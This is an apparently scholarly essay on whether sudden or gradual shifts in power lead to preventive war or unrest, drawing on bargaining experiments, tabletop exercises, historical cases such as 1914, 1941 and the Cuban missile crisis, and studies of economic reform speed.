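With a 70 per cent chance of continuing, a pair can expect about 3.3 prizes. Fighting at once earns the declining player 2.13 points on average, while peace earns only 1.56 even with an offer of the entire first prize, so the declining player should always fight. With a 30 per cent chance of continuing, fighting earns only 0.80, and an offer of about 0.73 of the first prize is enough to keep the peace. The model's prediction switches from peace to war when the chance of continuing passes 50 per cent.

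Each student played one game against each of the 11 others in the session, then repeated the whole set. Sessions lasted about an hour, and average earnings were $17 in the group with the short future and $24 in the other. In the second set of games, declining players refused 63 per cent of first offers when the future was likely to arrive and 51 per cent when it was not. The difference is in the direction the model predicts, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test). The model's more precise prediction, that declining players would refuse every time in one group and never in the other, was badly wrong.

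But many of the refusals in the supposedly peaceful group were reasonable, because rising players there offered 0.63 on average, less than the 0.73 that the model requires. The difference between the groups is much clearer among offers of at least 0.7, of which declining players refused 35 per cent in the supposedly peaceful group and 61 per cent in the other. Even the 35 per cent probably includes some reasonable refusals, because an offer of exactly 0.7 is slightly too small.

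In the first set of games the two groups refused at almost the same rate, 55 and 54 per cent, so the predicted difference appeared only with practice. Tingley expects political leaders to understand such situations better than beginners do, but few leaders have faced even one decision about preventive war.

The treatment also changed the share of the total that fighting destroyed. The two fees add up to 0.4 points, which is 28 per cent of what the players can expect to divide when the future is short and 12 per cent when it is long. Some of the extra fighting may therefore have come from this smaller loss and not from concern about the future.

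Another laboratory experiment compared the commitment problem with private information, the other standard explanation of war. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict, but private information made no significant difference when power was shifting. A companion study of Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 gave similar results.

### No sharp line between peace and war

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) ran a larger set of experiments that varied the odds and the cost of fighting, with 470 participants recruited from a student pool in Nanjing, China. In each of the game's two stages, the rising player proposes how to divide 10 tokens. If the declining player fights in either stage, any earlier agreement is void, both players pay a fee and a lottery awards all 20 tokens to one of them. Participants played 20 rounds, and those in the three main versions earned about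 $10 on average.

In the basic version, the declining player has an 80 per cent chance of winning in the first stage but only 30 per cent in the second, and fighting costs each player 5 tokens. Fighting in the first stage therefore earns the declining player 11 tokens on average (80 per cent of 20, less 5). The rising player can offer no more than 10 in the first stage and has no reason to offer anything in the second, so the model predicts war. If the declining player instead starts with a 70 per cent chance of winning, fighting earns 9 on average, and the model predicts peace. Two further versions keep the 80 per cent starting chance but change the cost of fighting to 9 tokens or 1.

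| Version | Value of fighting at once, in tokens | Model's prediction | Declining players who fought at once | The same, when offered all 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance, cost of 9 | 7 | peace | 27% | 8% |
| 70% chance, cost of 5 | 9 | peace | 41% | 25% |
| 80% chance, cost of 5 | 11 | war | 57% | 47% |
| 80% chance, cost of 1 | 15 | war | 72% | 65% |

People fought more often as fighting became more valuable, but the frequency did not jump at the point where the model predicts a switch from peace to war. A threshold from the bargaining models is therefore better read as one point in a gradual rise in risk than as a boundary between peace and war.

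The peaceful choices in the basic version are fairly easy to understand. Fighting gives the declining player an 80 per cent chance of gaining 15 tokens and a 20 per cent chance of losing 5. Someone who dislikes risk may well prefer a certain 10, especially since that splits the 20 tokens equally. The fighting in the second row is harder to explain, because a quarter of the declining players who were offered all 10 tokens turned them down for a gamble worth 9 on average.

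Abbink and colleagues conclude that a larger shift in power causes more preventive wars. Their comparison supports this less directly than it seems, because they made the shift smaller by weakening the declining player at the start, without changing the final odds. The model's prediction depends on the declining player's starting strength. If fighting costs 5 tokens, the model predicts war even if that player's chance of winning falls only from 80 to 75 per cent, because fighting at once is worth 11 tokens and peace at most 10. It predicts peace even if the chance falls from 70 per cent to zero, because an offer of 9 tokens in the first stage is enough to prevent war. The result is at least as consistent with Schub's finding that much stronger states are more likely to attack a rising rival as it is with the idea that large shifts are dangerous.

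The cost of fighting had a clearer effect. In the version with the highest cost, preventive wars nearly disappeared in the later rounds, when rising players almost always offered all 10 tokens. Declining players had often fought when offered less, although in the model 7 tokens should have been enough. They seem to have insisted on an equal split, which rising players learned to offer.

### Promises, conversation and repeated dealings

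The commitment problem was clear in the basic version. Rising players who reached the second stage offered an average of about half a token out of 10, so declining players had good reason to fear that stage. Rising players could announce a second-stage offer in advance, but the announcement was not binding and had no detectable effect on whether declining players fought.

In another version, the computer forced rising players to keep their announced offers. The rate of preventive war fell from 57 to 44 per cent, although the model predicts a fall to zero. War persisted partly because 42 per cent of rising players' combined offers were below the 11 tokens that the declining player could expect from fighting. Declining players fought after 60 per cent of these low offers, but also after 32 per cent of the offers that should have satisfied them.

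Letting the two players exchange non-binding messages for two minutes before each round had a larger effect, reducing the rate of preventive war to 29 per cent. Many pairs agreed to split the 20 tokens equally, either by giving the declining player all 10 at once or by giving 5 in each stage. The second plan requires trust, because the rising player can keep everything in the second stage. Declining players fought after 66 per cent of first-stage offers of 5 tokens in the basic version, but after only 31 per cent when the players could talk first.

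Playing with the same partner for all 20 rounds also reduced preventive war, to 37 per cent, but pairs that had fought in earlier rounds were more likely to fight again. Repeated interaction suits rivals who will face each other in many similar disputes. It would help less if a single breakthrough permanently settled which side was stronger, because the rising side would then have little reason to protect its reputation.

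Having money at stake may also change how people treat a weaker rival. In the survey experiments in Tingley's *Rising Power on the Mind*, members of the public read about an international dispute and proposed what the United States should do. When the United States was the declining power, a larger shift in power made respondents more worried about the other side's credibility and more willing to support force. When it was the rising power, most respondents did not want to take advantage of its new strength. The rising players in Nanjing, who could keep what they took, were far less restrained.

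Public commitments also mattered more in the surveys than non-binding announcements did in Nanjing. A large shift in power had less effect on respondents' views if the two countries had publicly committed to the existing division of territory. Tingley attributes this to a preference for consistency, which many people hold even when nothing enforces a promise. A government could perhaps use that preference to build support at home for restraint, but it would still have to judge whether its rival's leaders shared it.

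### How an experiment could test speed

These experiments vary the chance that the game continues, the starting odds, the cost of fighting and the size of the shift, but they don't compare the same shift at different speeds. Dong and Huang (2026) plan a closer test in *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*. In their game, economic integration enlarges the total prize but "accelerates the power shift" towards the rising player. They expect war at a medium level of integration, where the shift is already large but sanctions are weak. At a high level they expect peace, because the declining player can threaten severe sanctions. But the game has only two stages, so a faster shift is also a larger one by the second stage.

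A small change to Tingley's game would separate the two. Suppose the chance of continuing is 70 per cent and the rising player's chance of winning the lottery still goes from 30 to 70 per cent, but in equal steps instead of all at once. The model still predicts war with two steps of 20 points, but it predicts peace with three steps of about 13.

With three steps, fighting in the first period is worth 2.13 points to the declining player, as before. Fighting in the second period, after a single step, is worth 1.69. If the rising player hands over the whole first prize, peace is worth 1 plus 70 per cent of 1.69, or 2.18, so a deal is barely possible. The rising player would have to offer about 95 per cent of the first prize. That is a large share, but rising players gave away the entire first-stage prize in 54 per cent of rounds in the basic version of the Nanjing game.

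If players fought much less often with three steps than with one, this would be direct evidence that gradual change helps, since the total shift and what players knew about it would be the same in both cases. An experimenter could also test the value of foresight by telling only some pairs that the shift was coming.

Such an experiment would still involve small sums and no loss of life. The models require only the right pattern of gains and losses, whatever the size of the stakes, and experimenters can reproduce that with a few dollars. But an all-out war between nuclear powers would have a different pattern, because both sides could lose almost everything. The version with the highest cost of fighting is probably the closest to such a war, and it produced the fewest wars. A student also decides alone, whereas a president hears from generals, allies and political opponents, any of whom might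 discourage a rash decision or press for one.

### Tabletop exercises

Governments and research groups study such decisions with *tabletop exercises*. Participants take roles such as a head of government or the director of an AI company, and the organisers reveal a scenario in stages. In an exercise about an AI breakthrough, they might announce that one country's systems have begun to do most of its AI research, then ask the participants playing the rival government what they want to know and what they will do.

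Policy exercises can reveal things that a laboratory experiment with students dividing tokens would not. An experienced official may think of options that no model contains, such as secretly contacting the other side's scientists or asking an ally to propose inspections. The discussion can also show that two agencies each expect the other to act, or that a team cannot tell a real breakthrough from a boast.

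The organisers of a policy exercise choose how fast AI advances, how much warning the players get and how large the lead becomes. If every team faces a sudden breakthrough and most consider an attack, nobody can tell whether they would have done so after a slower advance. The format also makes events feel rushed. An exercise that fits one year into six hours gives players about ten minutes for every ten days, so even a gradual change leaves them little time to consult anyone.

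Organisers could fix part of this by randomly assigning teams to a fast or a slow version of the same scenario, with equal discussion time at each decision. They would need many teams. If seven of ten teams attacked in the fast version and four of ten in the slow one, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance more than a third of the time if speed had no effect.

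## Historical cases of new weapons and rising powers

Leaders facing a real shift in power have far more to lose than students dividing tokens. The leaders' letters, minutes and war plans also often record what they expected to happen. The cases here include slow and sudden shifts, some of which ended in war, and a case involving a weapon that did not exist.

### Britain gives way to the United States

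The American economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s and was more than twice as large by 1913. British leaders could see that American power would keep growing. In 1902 Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, wrote to a colleague that Britain could have reduced the power of the United States to a manageable level by intervening in the American Civil War, and that no country gets such a chance twice. By then Britain was making concessions. It had accepted arbitration over Venezuela's border after American threats in 1895, and in 1901 it let the United States build a canal across Central America alone. Within a few years it had also withdrawn most of its warships from American waters.

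The outcome looked less certain at the time than it does now. Chadefaux cites a 1919 letter to President Wilson from his adviser Edward House, who thought relations with Britain were beginning to resemble those between Britain and Germany before the war. The naval treaty of 1922 eased the tension, but in 1927 a senior British diplomat warned that war with America was not unthinkable, and American officers still kept a plan for war with the British Empire in the 1930s.

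America's slow rise gave Britain time to settle their disputes one by one, but Britain had other reasons to avoid war. Canada was hard to defend, and Germany was a closer danger that kept British ships in the North Sea. Britain also had fairly little to fear from American predominance. Few British leaders expected to fight the United States later, which in Levy's account weakens the motive for a preventive war. They might therefore have accepted a much faster American rise too.

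### Germany's fear of Russia

Russia's population and industry had been growing for decades before 1914, but German generals were worried about 1917. By that year, an army programme that became law in July 1914 was due to add nearly half a million men to Russia's peacetime army. French loans were also paying for railways towards the German frontier. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia could deploy its full army, and each new railway shortened the time Russia needed. A few years of construction could therefore ruin the plan, even though the economic growth behind Russia's military expansion had taken a generation.

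The German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told the Kaiser's advisers in 1912: "I believe a war to be unavoidable and: the sooner the better." Levy notes that many German and Austrian leaders shared this fatalism.

Historians disagree about how much this fear explains. Fritz Fischer argued that Germany fought an unprovoked war of aggression. He would call a war preventive only if the other side really intended to attack within a few years, which excludes Germany's war if Russia had no such intention. Levy objects that this definition conveniently supports Fischer's thesis, and that German leaders' beliefs are what matter. V. R. Berghahn thought the ruling elites feared both defeat abroad and upheaval at home, and came to see an offensive war as their only way out.

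The dispute is hard to settle from the documents, because German leaders had reasons to look defensive whatever their motives. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, insisted that Russia mobilise first because he worried about Britain's reaction and about the Social Democrats, who he believed would vote to fund only a defensive war. If Fischer is right, Germany might have fought even if Russia had not been growing, and the case would be poor evidence about shifts in power.

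Levy argues that speed might matter for one reason in particular, which is that a declining state has a stronger incentive to fight when it has less time to find allies or rebuild its industry. Germany tried to strengthen itself by enlarging its army in 1913, but its main ally, Austria-Hungary, was weakening. Levy also considers it particularly dangerous when a government fears both a long decline and an imminent attack. In the last days of July 1914, German leaders were thinking about how strong Russia would be in 1917 while watching its army mobilise.

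### Japan chooses war in 1941

In July 1940 the American Congress voted to enlarge the navy by about 70 per cent. Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to fall from roughly 70 per cent of America's strength in late 1941 to about 30 per cent by 1944. A year after the vote, when Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from America and had less than two years' supply in reserve, so in addition to the naval decline its planners expected over several years, it now faced running short of oil within months.

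Japan could have sought a settlement by withdrawing from Indochina and China, but its leaders were unwilling to give up what they had been fighting for in China since 1937. They chose war with little confidence that they would win. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned that he could promise success only for the first six months or a year, and Japan surrendered less than four years after the attack.

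According to Levy, weaker states rarely start preventive wars because their chances of winning are poor even if they attack at once. Japan was much weaker than the United States overall but stronger in its own region. Levy suggests that both governments may have acted preventively. Japan tried to secure its regional lead while it still could, and the United States put strong pressure on Japan partly to protect its own position in the world.

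Both sides had warning. American shipbuilding was public, and Japanese planners could calculate roughly when their position would become hopeless. That let them choose when to attack, but it did not lead to a settlement they were willing to accept. American leaders hoped the oil embargo would restrain Japan, but it made waiting much more harmful to Japan.

### A new battleship and a misunderstood ship

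HMS *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906, only fourteen months after British shipbuilders laid its keel. It carried ten heavy guns, while most earlier battleships carried four, and its turbine engines made it faster. Older battleships were suddenly obsolete. Britain had far more of them than any other country, so by building *Dreadnought* it gave up much of its own lead.

Britain's HMS Dreadnought was a sudden advance in battleship design, but the idea behind it was already known. An Italian engineer had published a similar design in 1903, and the American and Japanese navies were already planning ships with more heavy guns. Germany began building its first ship of this kind in 1907. Because a fleet of them took years to build, Britain and Germany could see what the other was doing and respond, and Britain stayed ahead. This led to an expensive arms race and a public panic in Britain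 in 1909, but neither country launched a preventive attack.

In 1904, before the ship was built, Admiral John Fisher, the head of the British navy, had already suggested destroying the growing German fleet in harbour. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study written for the Office of Net Assessment, which examines long-term military trends for the Pentagon, mentions British talk of "Copenhagening" rival fleets. The word refers to Britain's attack on Copenhagen in 1807, when Britain seized the Danish navy to keep it from Napoleon.

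By 1912 the naval race was slowing. Chadefaux notes that both governments came to see restraint as in their interest, mainly because Britain had made clear that it would match whatever Germany built. Germany's aim in slowing down was not to prevent a war, and the European war still began two years later with a crisis in the Balkans.

The aircraft carrier took much longer to affect the balance of power. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, dates its debut to 1917, in the British navy. The British long regarded carriers mainly as scouts for their battleships, while the Japanese and American navies recognised that aircraft could be the fleet's main weapon. In 1941 Japan grouped its large carriers into one striking force, and that December six of them launched about 350 aircraft against Pearl Harbor.

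Aircraft carriers had been visible for 24 years, and American officers had rehearsed a carrier attack on Pearl Harbor in 1932, but one navy quickly changed how it organised them. A government that had counted its rivals' carriers could therefore have badly misjudged their strength. Chyba argues that upsetting the naval order took the invention itself, enough carriers and suitable ways of using them. More generally, he thinks adoption depends on money, organisation and how far a new technology threatens established practices and the officers whose status rests on them. In Britain, the air force controlled naval aircraft for most of the period between the wars, which made it harder for the navy to experiment.

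The same technology can also have different effects depending on where a country puts it. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union fitted single missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets. If a missile with ten warheads sits in a silo, an enemy may be able to destroy all ten with one or two of its own warheads, which makes a first strike tempting. The enemy can't target the same missile on a submarine it cannot find, although Chyba notes that the missile could still make the enemy fear an overwhelming attack.

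### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. During those years the stronger side, the United States, had the motive for preventive war because it knew it would eventually lose its monopoly.

The American advantage was smaller than the power of a single bomb might suggest. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) shows that military planners saw atomic bombing as an extension of the Second World War's bombing campaigns against enemy industry, rather than as something revolutionary. Their first plan for war with the Soviet Union, called Pincher, combined an atomic air offensive with a naval blockade and preparations for an invasion. In 1949 the military's Harmon Report estimated that atomic attacks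 on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but would not much weaken the public's will to fight and might even strengthen it. Meanwhile the Soviet army could overrun much of Western Europe.

Several prominent people favoured using the monopoly anyway, either to threaten the Soviet Union or to attack it. *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Blackwell's review of George Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly*, lists the mathematician John von Neumann, Winston Churchill and the philosopher Bertrand Russell among those Quester discusses. To prevent a later war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, Russell was prepared to threaten war while only one side had them, and to carry out the threat if necessary. He hoped for a world government that would make the solution permanent. Quester doubted that attacking the Soviet Union would have permanently solved the problem of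 nuclear weapons.

The idea also reached President Truman. A board that had studied atomic tests at Bikini Atoll recommended in 1947 that the United States rethink what counts as aggression and be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. According to Gentile, the Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed the paragraphs containing this recommendation so that Truman could consider them carefully, and told him that such a large policy change was a political decision. Truman never adopted the recommendation, and wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

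Two of the boldest public appeals for preventive war came only after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the air force's chief of staff removed him from his post.

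A few months earlier, *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's secret review of American strategy, had considered and rejected such a war. The Council doubted that an atomic attack, even one that destroyed every target, would make the Soviet Union seek terms or would stop its army from occupying Western Europe. The review also warned that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, that many people in allied countries would doubt it was just, and that a stable international order would be hard to build afterwards. It accepted striking first only if a Soviet attack was already on its way or about to begin.

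The review proposed a rapid military build-up instead. It projected that the Soviet threat would become most serious around 1954 if nothing changed, and the build-up was meant to postpone that date. This was a remedy of the kind Levy describes, and the United States could afford it, whereas Japan in 1941 had no comparable way to reverse its decline.

Scholars differ over the main reason for American restraint. The Office of Net Assessment's study gives most weight to a moral aversion to starting wars. Quester similarly argued that a liberal democracy could not have begun a war of mass destruction in cold blood. But the shortage of bombs and the danger to Western Europe also discouraged an attack, so the evidence does not show which reason was decisive. A dictatorship with the same monopoly might have attacked if moral aversion was the decisive reason, but if it was the shortage of bombs,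 even a democracy might have attacked once it had more of them.

Poor intelligence may also have reduced the pressure to act. American analysts considered 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, so in early 1949 many officials thought they had several more years.

### Missiles that the Soviet Union could take home

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, from where they could reach much of the United States. An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, before all the missiles were ready to fire. President Kennedy's military advisers favoured an air attack, but he chose to use warships to stop further shipments. He called this a "quarantine" because a blockade would more clearly have been an act of war.

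On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

American officials disagreed about how much the Soviet missiles in Cuba would change the balance of power. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, thought they made no military difference, while the Joint Chiefs thought they made a substantial one. The Soviet Union had far fewer intercontinental missiles than the United States, and the Office of Net Assessment's study suggests that Khrushchev may have wanted to make up for this shortage quickly or to deter an American invasion of Cuba.

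Chadefaux treats the Cuban missile crisis as a case of bargaining over power, since the missiles would have greatly strengthened the Soviet Union's position once they became operational. The two governments reached a deal within two weeks, so a sudden shift can leave enough time for negotiation if both sides concentrate on negotiating. But missiles are unusually easy to bargain over because they can be removed and counted. Soviet crews could load them onto ships, and American aircraft could count them on deck.

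Secrecy had hurt the Soviet Union diplomatically. In the United Nations debate, most states accepted the American action, partly because Soviet officials had denied sending the missiles. By contrast, the Security Council, including the United States, condemned Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The Office of Net Assessment's study attributes the difference partly to Israel having bombed its target, while Kennedy had only threatened force.

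The peaceful settlement also owed something to luck, because the risk of war had not been small. On 27 October Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, and American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

### Iraq's missing weapons

In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to stop a shift in power that was not taking place. American intelligence agencies had judged in October 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and could have a bomb within the decade, or within a year if it obtained fissile material abroad. After the invasion, American investigators found that the programme had ended in 1991 and that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. More than 100,000 Iraqis died violently in the years that followed.

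Iraq's case resembles the model of hidden arming, since Saddam Hussein had obstructed inspectors for years. He later told American interrogators that he had worried more about revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran than about American punishment. Inspections that reassured Washington would also have shown Iran, a nearby enemy, how vulnerable he was.

In late 2002, under the threat of invasion, Saddam Hussein let the inspectors back in. By early March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency had reported finding no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The Office of Net Assessment's study defends the threat, because inspections would not have resumed without it, but suggests that Washington should have kept it in place while the inspectors finished. Washington had set the deadline itself, and Iraq's capabilities were not about to change in those weeks, so more time would have improved American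 knowledge at little military risk.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Speed | Size | Visibility | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and the United States | several decades | very large | obvious to both | peace, with some tension |
| Germany and Russia, 1914 | decades of growth, with rearmament due by 1917 | large, though partly expected | army laws and railways were public | war |
| Japan and the United States, 1941 | oil lost within weeks, naval decline over three years | very large | public | Japan attacked |
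| *Dreadnought*, 1906 | 14 months for one ship, years for a fleet | large in design, smaller in naval balance | idea public, some details secret | arms race, no preventive attack |
| Aircraft carrier | 24 years from debut to Pearl Harbor | large once navies used it well | ships public, their value disputed | transformed naval war |
| American nuclear monopoly | sudden in 1945, but the arsenal grew slowly | large, limited by the number of bombs | American bomb public, Soviet progress mostly hidden | no preventive war |
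| Cuba, 1962 | a few months | disputed | hidden, then discovered | negotiated removal |
| Iraq, 2003 | feared within months or years | none | suspected, inspectors found no evidence | invasion |

The American monopoly and the Cuban crisis refute the claim that sudden shifts always lead to war. The German case weakens the claim that gradual shifts are safe, but how much depends on whether one dates the shift from Russia's economic growth or from its rearmament. An analyst who knows that war followed can easily choose whichever date fits their theory.

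The cases cannot show how often either kind of shift leads to war. Four of them involved a sudden and real change (the *Dreadnought*, Japan's loss of oil, the American bomb and the missiles in Cuba), and one of the four led to war within months. Even if they were a random sample, one war in four cases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 to about 80 per cent. They are far from random, because historians write most about wars and famous crises and rarely write books about slow shifts that worried nobody.

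There are also too few cases to separate the effect of speed from the effects of everything else that differed between them. An ocean lay between Britain and the United States, while Germany and Russia shared a border. By 1962 both sides in the Cuban crisis had nuclear weapons, so a war would have been much more destructive than the one Japan faced in 1941. The cases overlap too, since Germany took part in both the naval race and the war of 1914, and Japan's carriers made its attack on Pearl Harbor possible.

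Written evidence about preventive war may also be misleading. Gentile found that American leaders were often cryptic when they advocated preventive war, because it conflicted with the ideal that their country never strikes first. The documents may therefore understate how much support it had. A successful preventive attack can also destroy the evidence that there was ever a threat.

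## Comparisons of sudden and gradual change inside societies

Changes inside a country often give researchers better comparisons than wars do. A reform or a machine may reach some towns years before others, while all of them go through the same national booms and slumps. These studies also measure different harms, mostly lost jobs, riots and early deaths.

### Growth that outruns institutions

Around 1960, many American officials believed that economic growth would make poor countries peaceful. This belief strongly influenced foreign aid when the government founded its aid agency, USAID, in 1961 (The American Interest, 2006). Olson (1963), in *Rapid Economic Growth as a Destabilizing Force*, argued the opposite. Rapid growth pulls people away from the villages, families and trades that supported them. It enriches some people who have little political influence and ruins others. Average income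 can rise even while most people get poorer. If ten people each earn 100, and three of them rise to 200 while the other seven fall to 90, the average goes up by 23 per cent.

Olson also expected rapid decline to cause unrest. He warned that even if unrest had accompanied every period of rapid growth, something else might have caused it. Russia, for example, industrialised quickly in the decades before its revolutions of 1917, but it also lost a war to Japan and then suffered enormous losses fighting Germany.

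Huntington (1965), in *Political Development and Political Decay*, put the blame on a mismatch of speeds. In many newly independent countries, people were entering politics much faster than parties, courts and civil services could develop to deal with their demands. Huntington's book *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968) condensed the argument into three ratios:

Social frustration = social mobilisation / economic development

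Political participation = social frustration / mobility opportunities

Political instability = political participation / political institutionalisation

Social mobilisation here means that people move to cities, go to school and read newspapers, which raises their expectations. Mobility opportunities are chances to get ahead without politics, such as a better job in another town. Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, but the ratios show what Huntington thought mattered. If participation triples while institutions double in strength, instability rises by half. If both double, instability stays the same, however fast they grow. Slow change can also be destabilising if institutions don't get stronger.

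The first ratio also shows how Huntington differs from Olson. Economic development is in the denominator, so faster growth reduces frustration unless it speeds up mobilisation just as much. A country whose economy grew rapidly while its cities and schools grew slowly would therefore worry Olson more than Huntington. Both men rejected the optimistic view of the time, which the Carnegie Endowment (2011) summarises as a belief that all good things went together.

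The claim is hard to test because researchers may judge a country's institutions weak partly because the country is unstable. To avoid this, they need to know when a particular rule or machine arrived and what happened afterwards in places that did not yet have it.

### Reforming in steps or all at once

The collapse of communism in Europe forced governments to choose how fast to replace their economic systems. Supporters of *shock therapy* wanted to free prices, open trade and cut subsidies within months, and usually to privatise state companies quickly. Supporters of *gradualism* wanted to introduce the reforms one after another. Many countries did some of both. Poland, for example, freed most prices on 1 January 1990 but took many years to sell its large state companies.

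Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, model a government that doesn't know whether its reforms will work. Going slowly helps mainly because the government can stop early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a package of two reforms is worth 100 if it suits the country, and that otherwise the government has to undo it at a cost of 60. If the government introduces one reform first, it loses 10 from running a half-changed system for a year, and another 10 from the delay if the package turns out to be good. But by the end of the year it knows whether the package works, and if it doesn't, the government can undo the single reform for 10 instead of 60.

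| Chance that the package works | Average value of both reforms at once | Average value of one reform first |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | −4 | 15 |
| 50% | 20 | 30 |
| 80% | 68 | 60 |

With a 35 per cent chance of success, voters would reject the whole package but might accept the first step, so gradual reform can be easier to start, as Dewatripont and Roland find. Doing everything at once is better when the chance of success is above two-thirds. The advantage of gradual reform also depends on learning something from the first step, as in the models of technology adoption described earlier. If the government learned nothing in the first year and went ahead anyway, gradual reform would be worth only 5 at even odds, compared with 20 for doing everything at once.

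Dewatripont and Roland add that a government can order its reforms so that each one creates supporters for the next. In *The Virtues of Gradualism and Legitimacy in the Transition* (1991), they consider a government that has to compensate workers who will lose their jobs. Gradual reform can be the best choice if paying all of them at once would cost too much. In their model, a government that controls the agenda can also win majority support for plans that leave the majority worse off over time, because it can threaten to seek its next majority among other workers. Workers in one industry might accept poor terms for fear that workers in the others would vote for something worse.

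Being able to undo a reform is an advantage only if the people who undo it have good reasons. Many advocates of shock therapy feared that former communists would return to power and reverse good reforms. According to *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies*, both fast reformers and gradualists wanted to make reform irreversible. The fast reformers hoped to leave their successors with too much to undo, while the gradualists hoped to build groups that would defend each step.

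### When half a reform is worse than none

A reform that stops halfway can do worse than either the old system or the new one. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The Transition to a Market Economy*, model a planned economy in which producers may sell to private firms at any price but to state firms only at the official price. Suppose a tonne of timber is worth 100 to a state factory, which may pay only 40, and 60 to a private workshop, which offers 50. The sawmill sells to the workshop, so the economy gets 60 of value from the timber instead of 100.

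The loss occurs only when an economy is partway between full planning and free prices. Under full planning, a ministry would have ordered the sawmill to supply the factory, and under free prices, the factory would have outbid the workshop. The theory describes a reform like the one that began in Russia in 1988, and an earlier one in China. China limited the damage by continuing to enforce deliveries at official prices and letting producers sell the rest on the market. So the danger comes from particular combinations of old and new rules, which some gradual reforms avoid.

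Partial reform also creates people who profit from it and don't want reform to go further. Economists often expected reform to follow a J-curve, in which conditions get worse before they get better, and worried that the early losers would vote to stop it. Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, argued that in post-communist countries the early winners were often the greater obstacle. A manager who could buy oil at the controlled Russian price and sell it abroad at the world price made a fortune, and would lose that income once Russia freed the domestic price. Gradual reform gives such people more time to use their money to block the next step.

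Comparisons of whole countries haven't settled which effect is larger. *On the speed of economic reform* uses data on growth and foreign investment, and finds that new reforms reduce growth at first, while reforms already in place raise it and attract investment. Reversals reduce growth. In simulations with these estimates, even a fairly small chance of reversal is enough to favour gradualism. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues instead that fast and extensive reform led to better results. But speed and extent can vary separately, so evidence about reforms that were both fast and extensive cannot show which of the two helped. Many of the fast reformers were also in Central Europe and the Baltic region, close to rich trading partners and with a good chance of joining the European Union.

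### French rule in Germany

Two centuries earlier, French armies had imposed sudden reform on part of Germany. After 1792 they occupied the Rhineland and later much of the north-west. The French abolished guilds, which controlled who could practise a trade, attacked the privileges of landlords, and introduced a civil code that made everyone equal before the law. Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011), in *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, treat this as a natural experiment, because France chose these territories for military and ideological reasons rather than for their economic prospects.

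They compare eight territories that France controlled for between 3 and 19 years with eleven that it did not control. Good income figures don't exist for the period, so they instead use the percentage of people living in towns of more than 5,000. Their preferred comparison leaves out the territories east of the river Elbe, where landlords had more power over peasants.

| Year | Under French rule | Others west of the Elbe | Gap in percentage points |
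|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 8.1 | 7.7 | 0.4 |
| 1800 | 11.8 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| 1850 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 2.6 |
| 1875 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 6.5 |
| 1900 | 43.6 | 35.6 | 8.0 |

Acemoglu and colleagues find no effect by 1850, a generation after the French had left, but faster growth of towns after that. Their main estimate is that 19 years of French rule raised the urban share of the population by about 12 percentage points by 1900. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval running from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 27. They say the evidence is fairly clear that the reforms did no lasting economic harm, but that the benefits are statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis.

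The averages in the table are also less favourable to reform when read as proportions. The urban share was 39 per cent higher in the territories under French rule than in the others west of the Elbe in 1800, and 22 per cent higher in 1900. The gap in percentage points grew partly because towns were growing everywhere.

The comparison also does little to isolate the effect of suddenness. Acemoglu and colleagues measure reform by averaging the number of years that four reforms had been in force. A territory that abolished its guilds overnight in 1795 would therefore score about the same as one that weakened them over decades before abolishing them in the same year. The study can show that early reform was better than late reform, but not that fast reform was better than slow reform.

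Kopsidis and Bromley (2015), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, dispute even the claim about early reform. They argue that 31 of 57 reform dates are wrong. For example, Acemoglu and colleagues treat equality before the law as ending in Westphalia in 1815 and returning only with the German civil code of 1900. Kopsidis and Bromley reply that Prussia, which took over Westphalia, never restored the old legal order. They also drop the abolition of serfdom as a separate reform, because serfdom had largely disappeared from western Germany before the French came. Their changes almost remove the head start of the territories under French rule:

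| Average years of reform by 1850 | Under French rule | Others west of the Elbe | East of the Elbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | 32.4 | 16.3 | 25.1 |
| Kopsidis and Bromley | 32.8 | 28.5 | 32.0 |

They also doubt that laws in force for only three to six years could have changed how people behaved half a century later, because habits are harder to change than laws. However, they say that 5 per cent of Germans lived under French rule for longer, while their own population data give 14 per cent.

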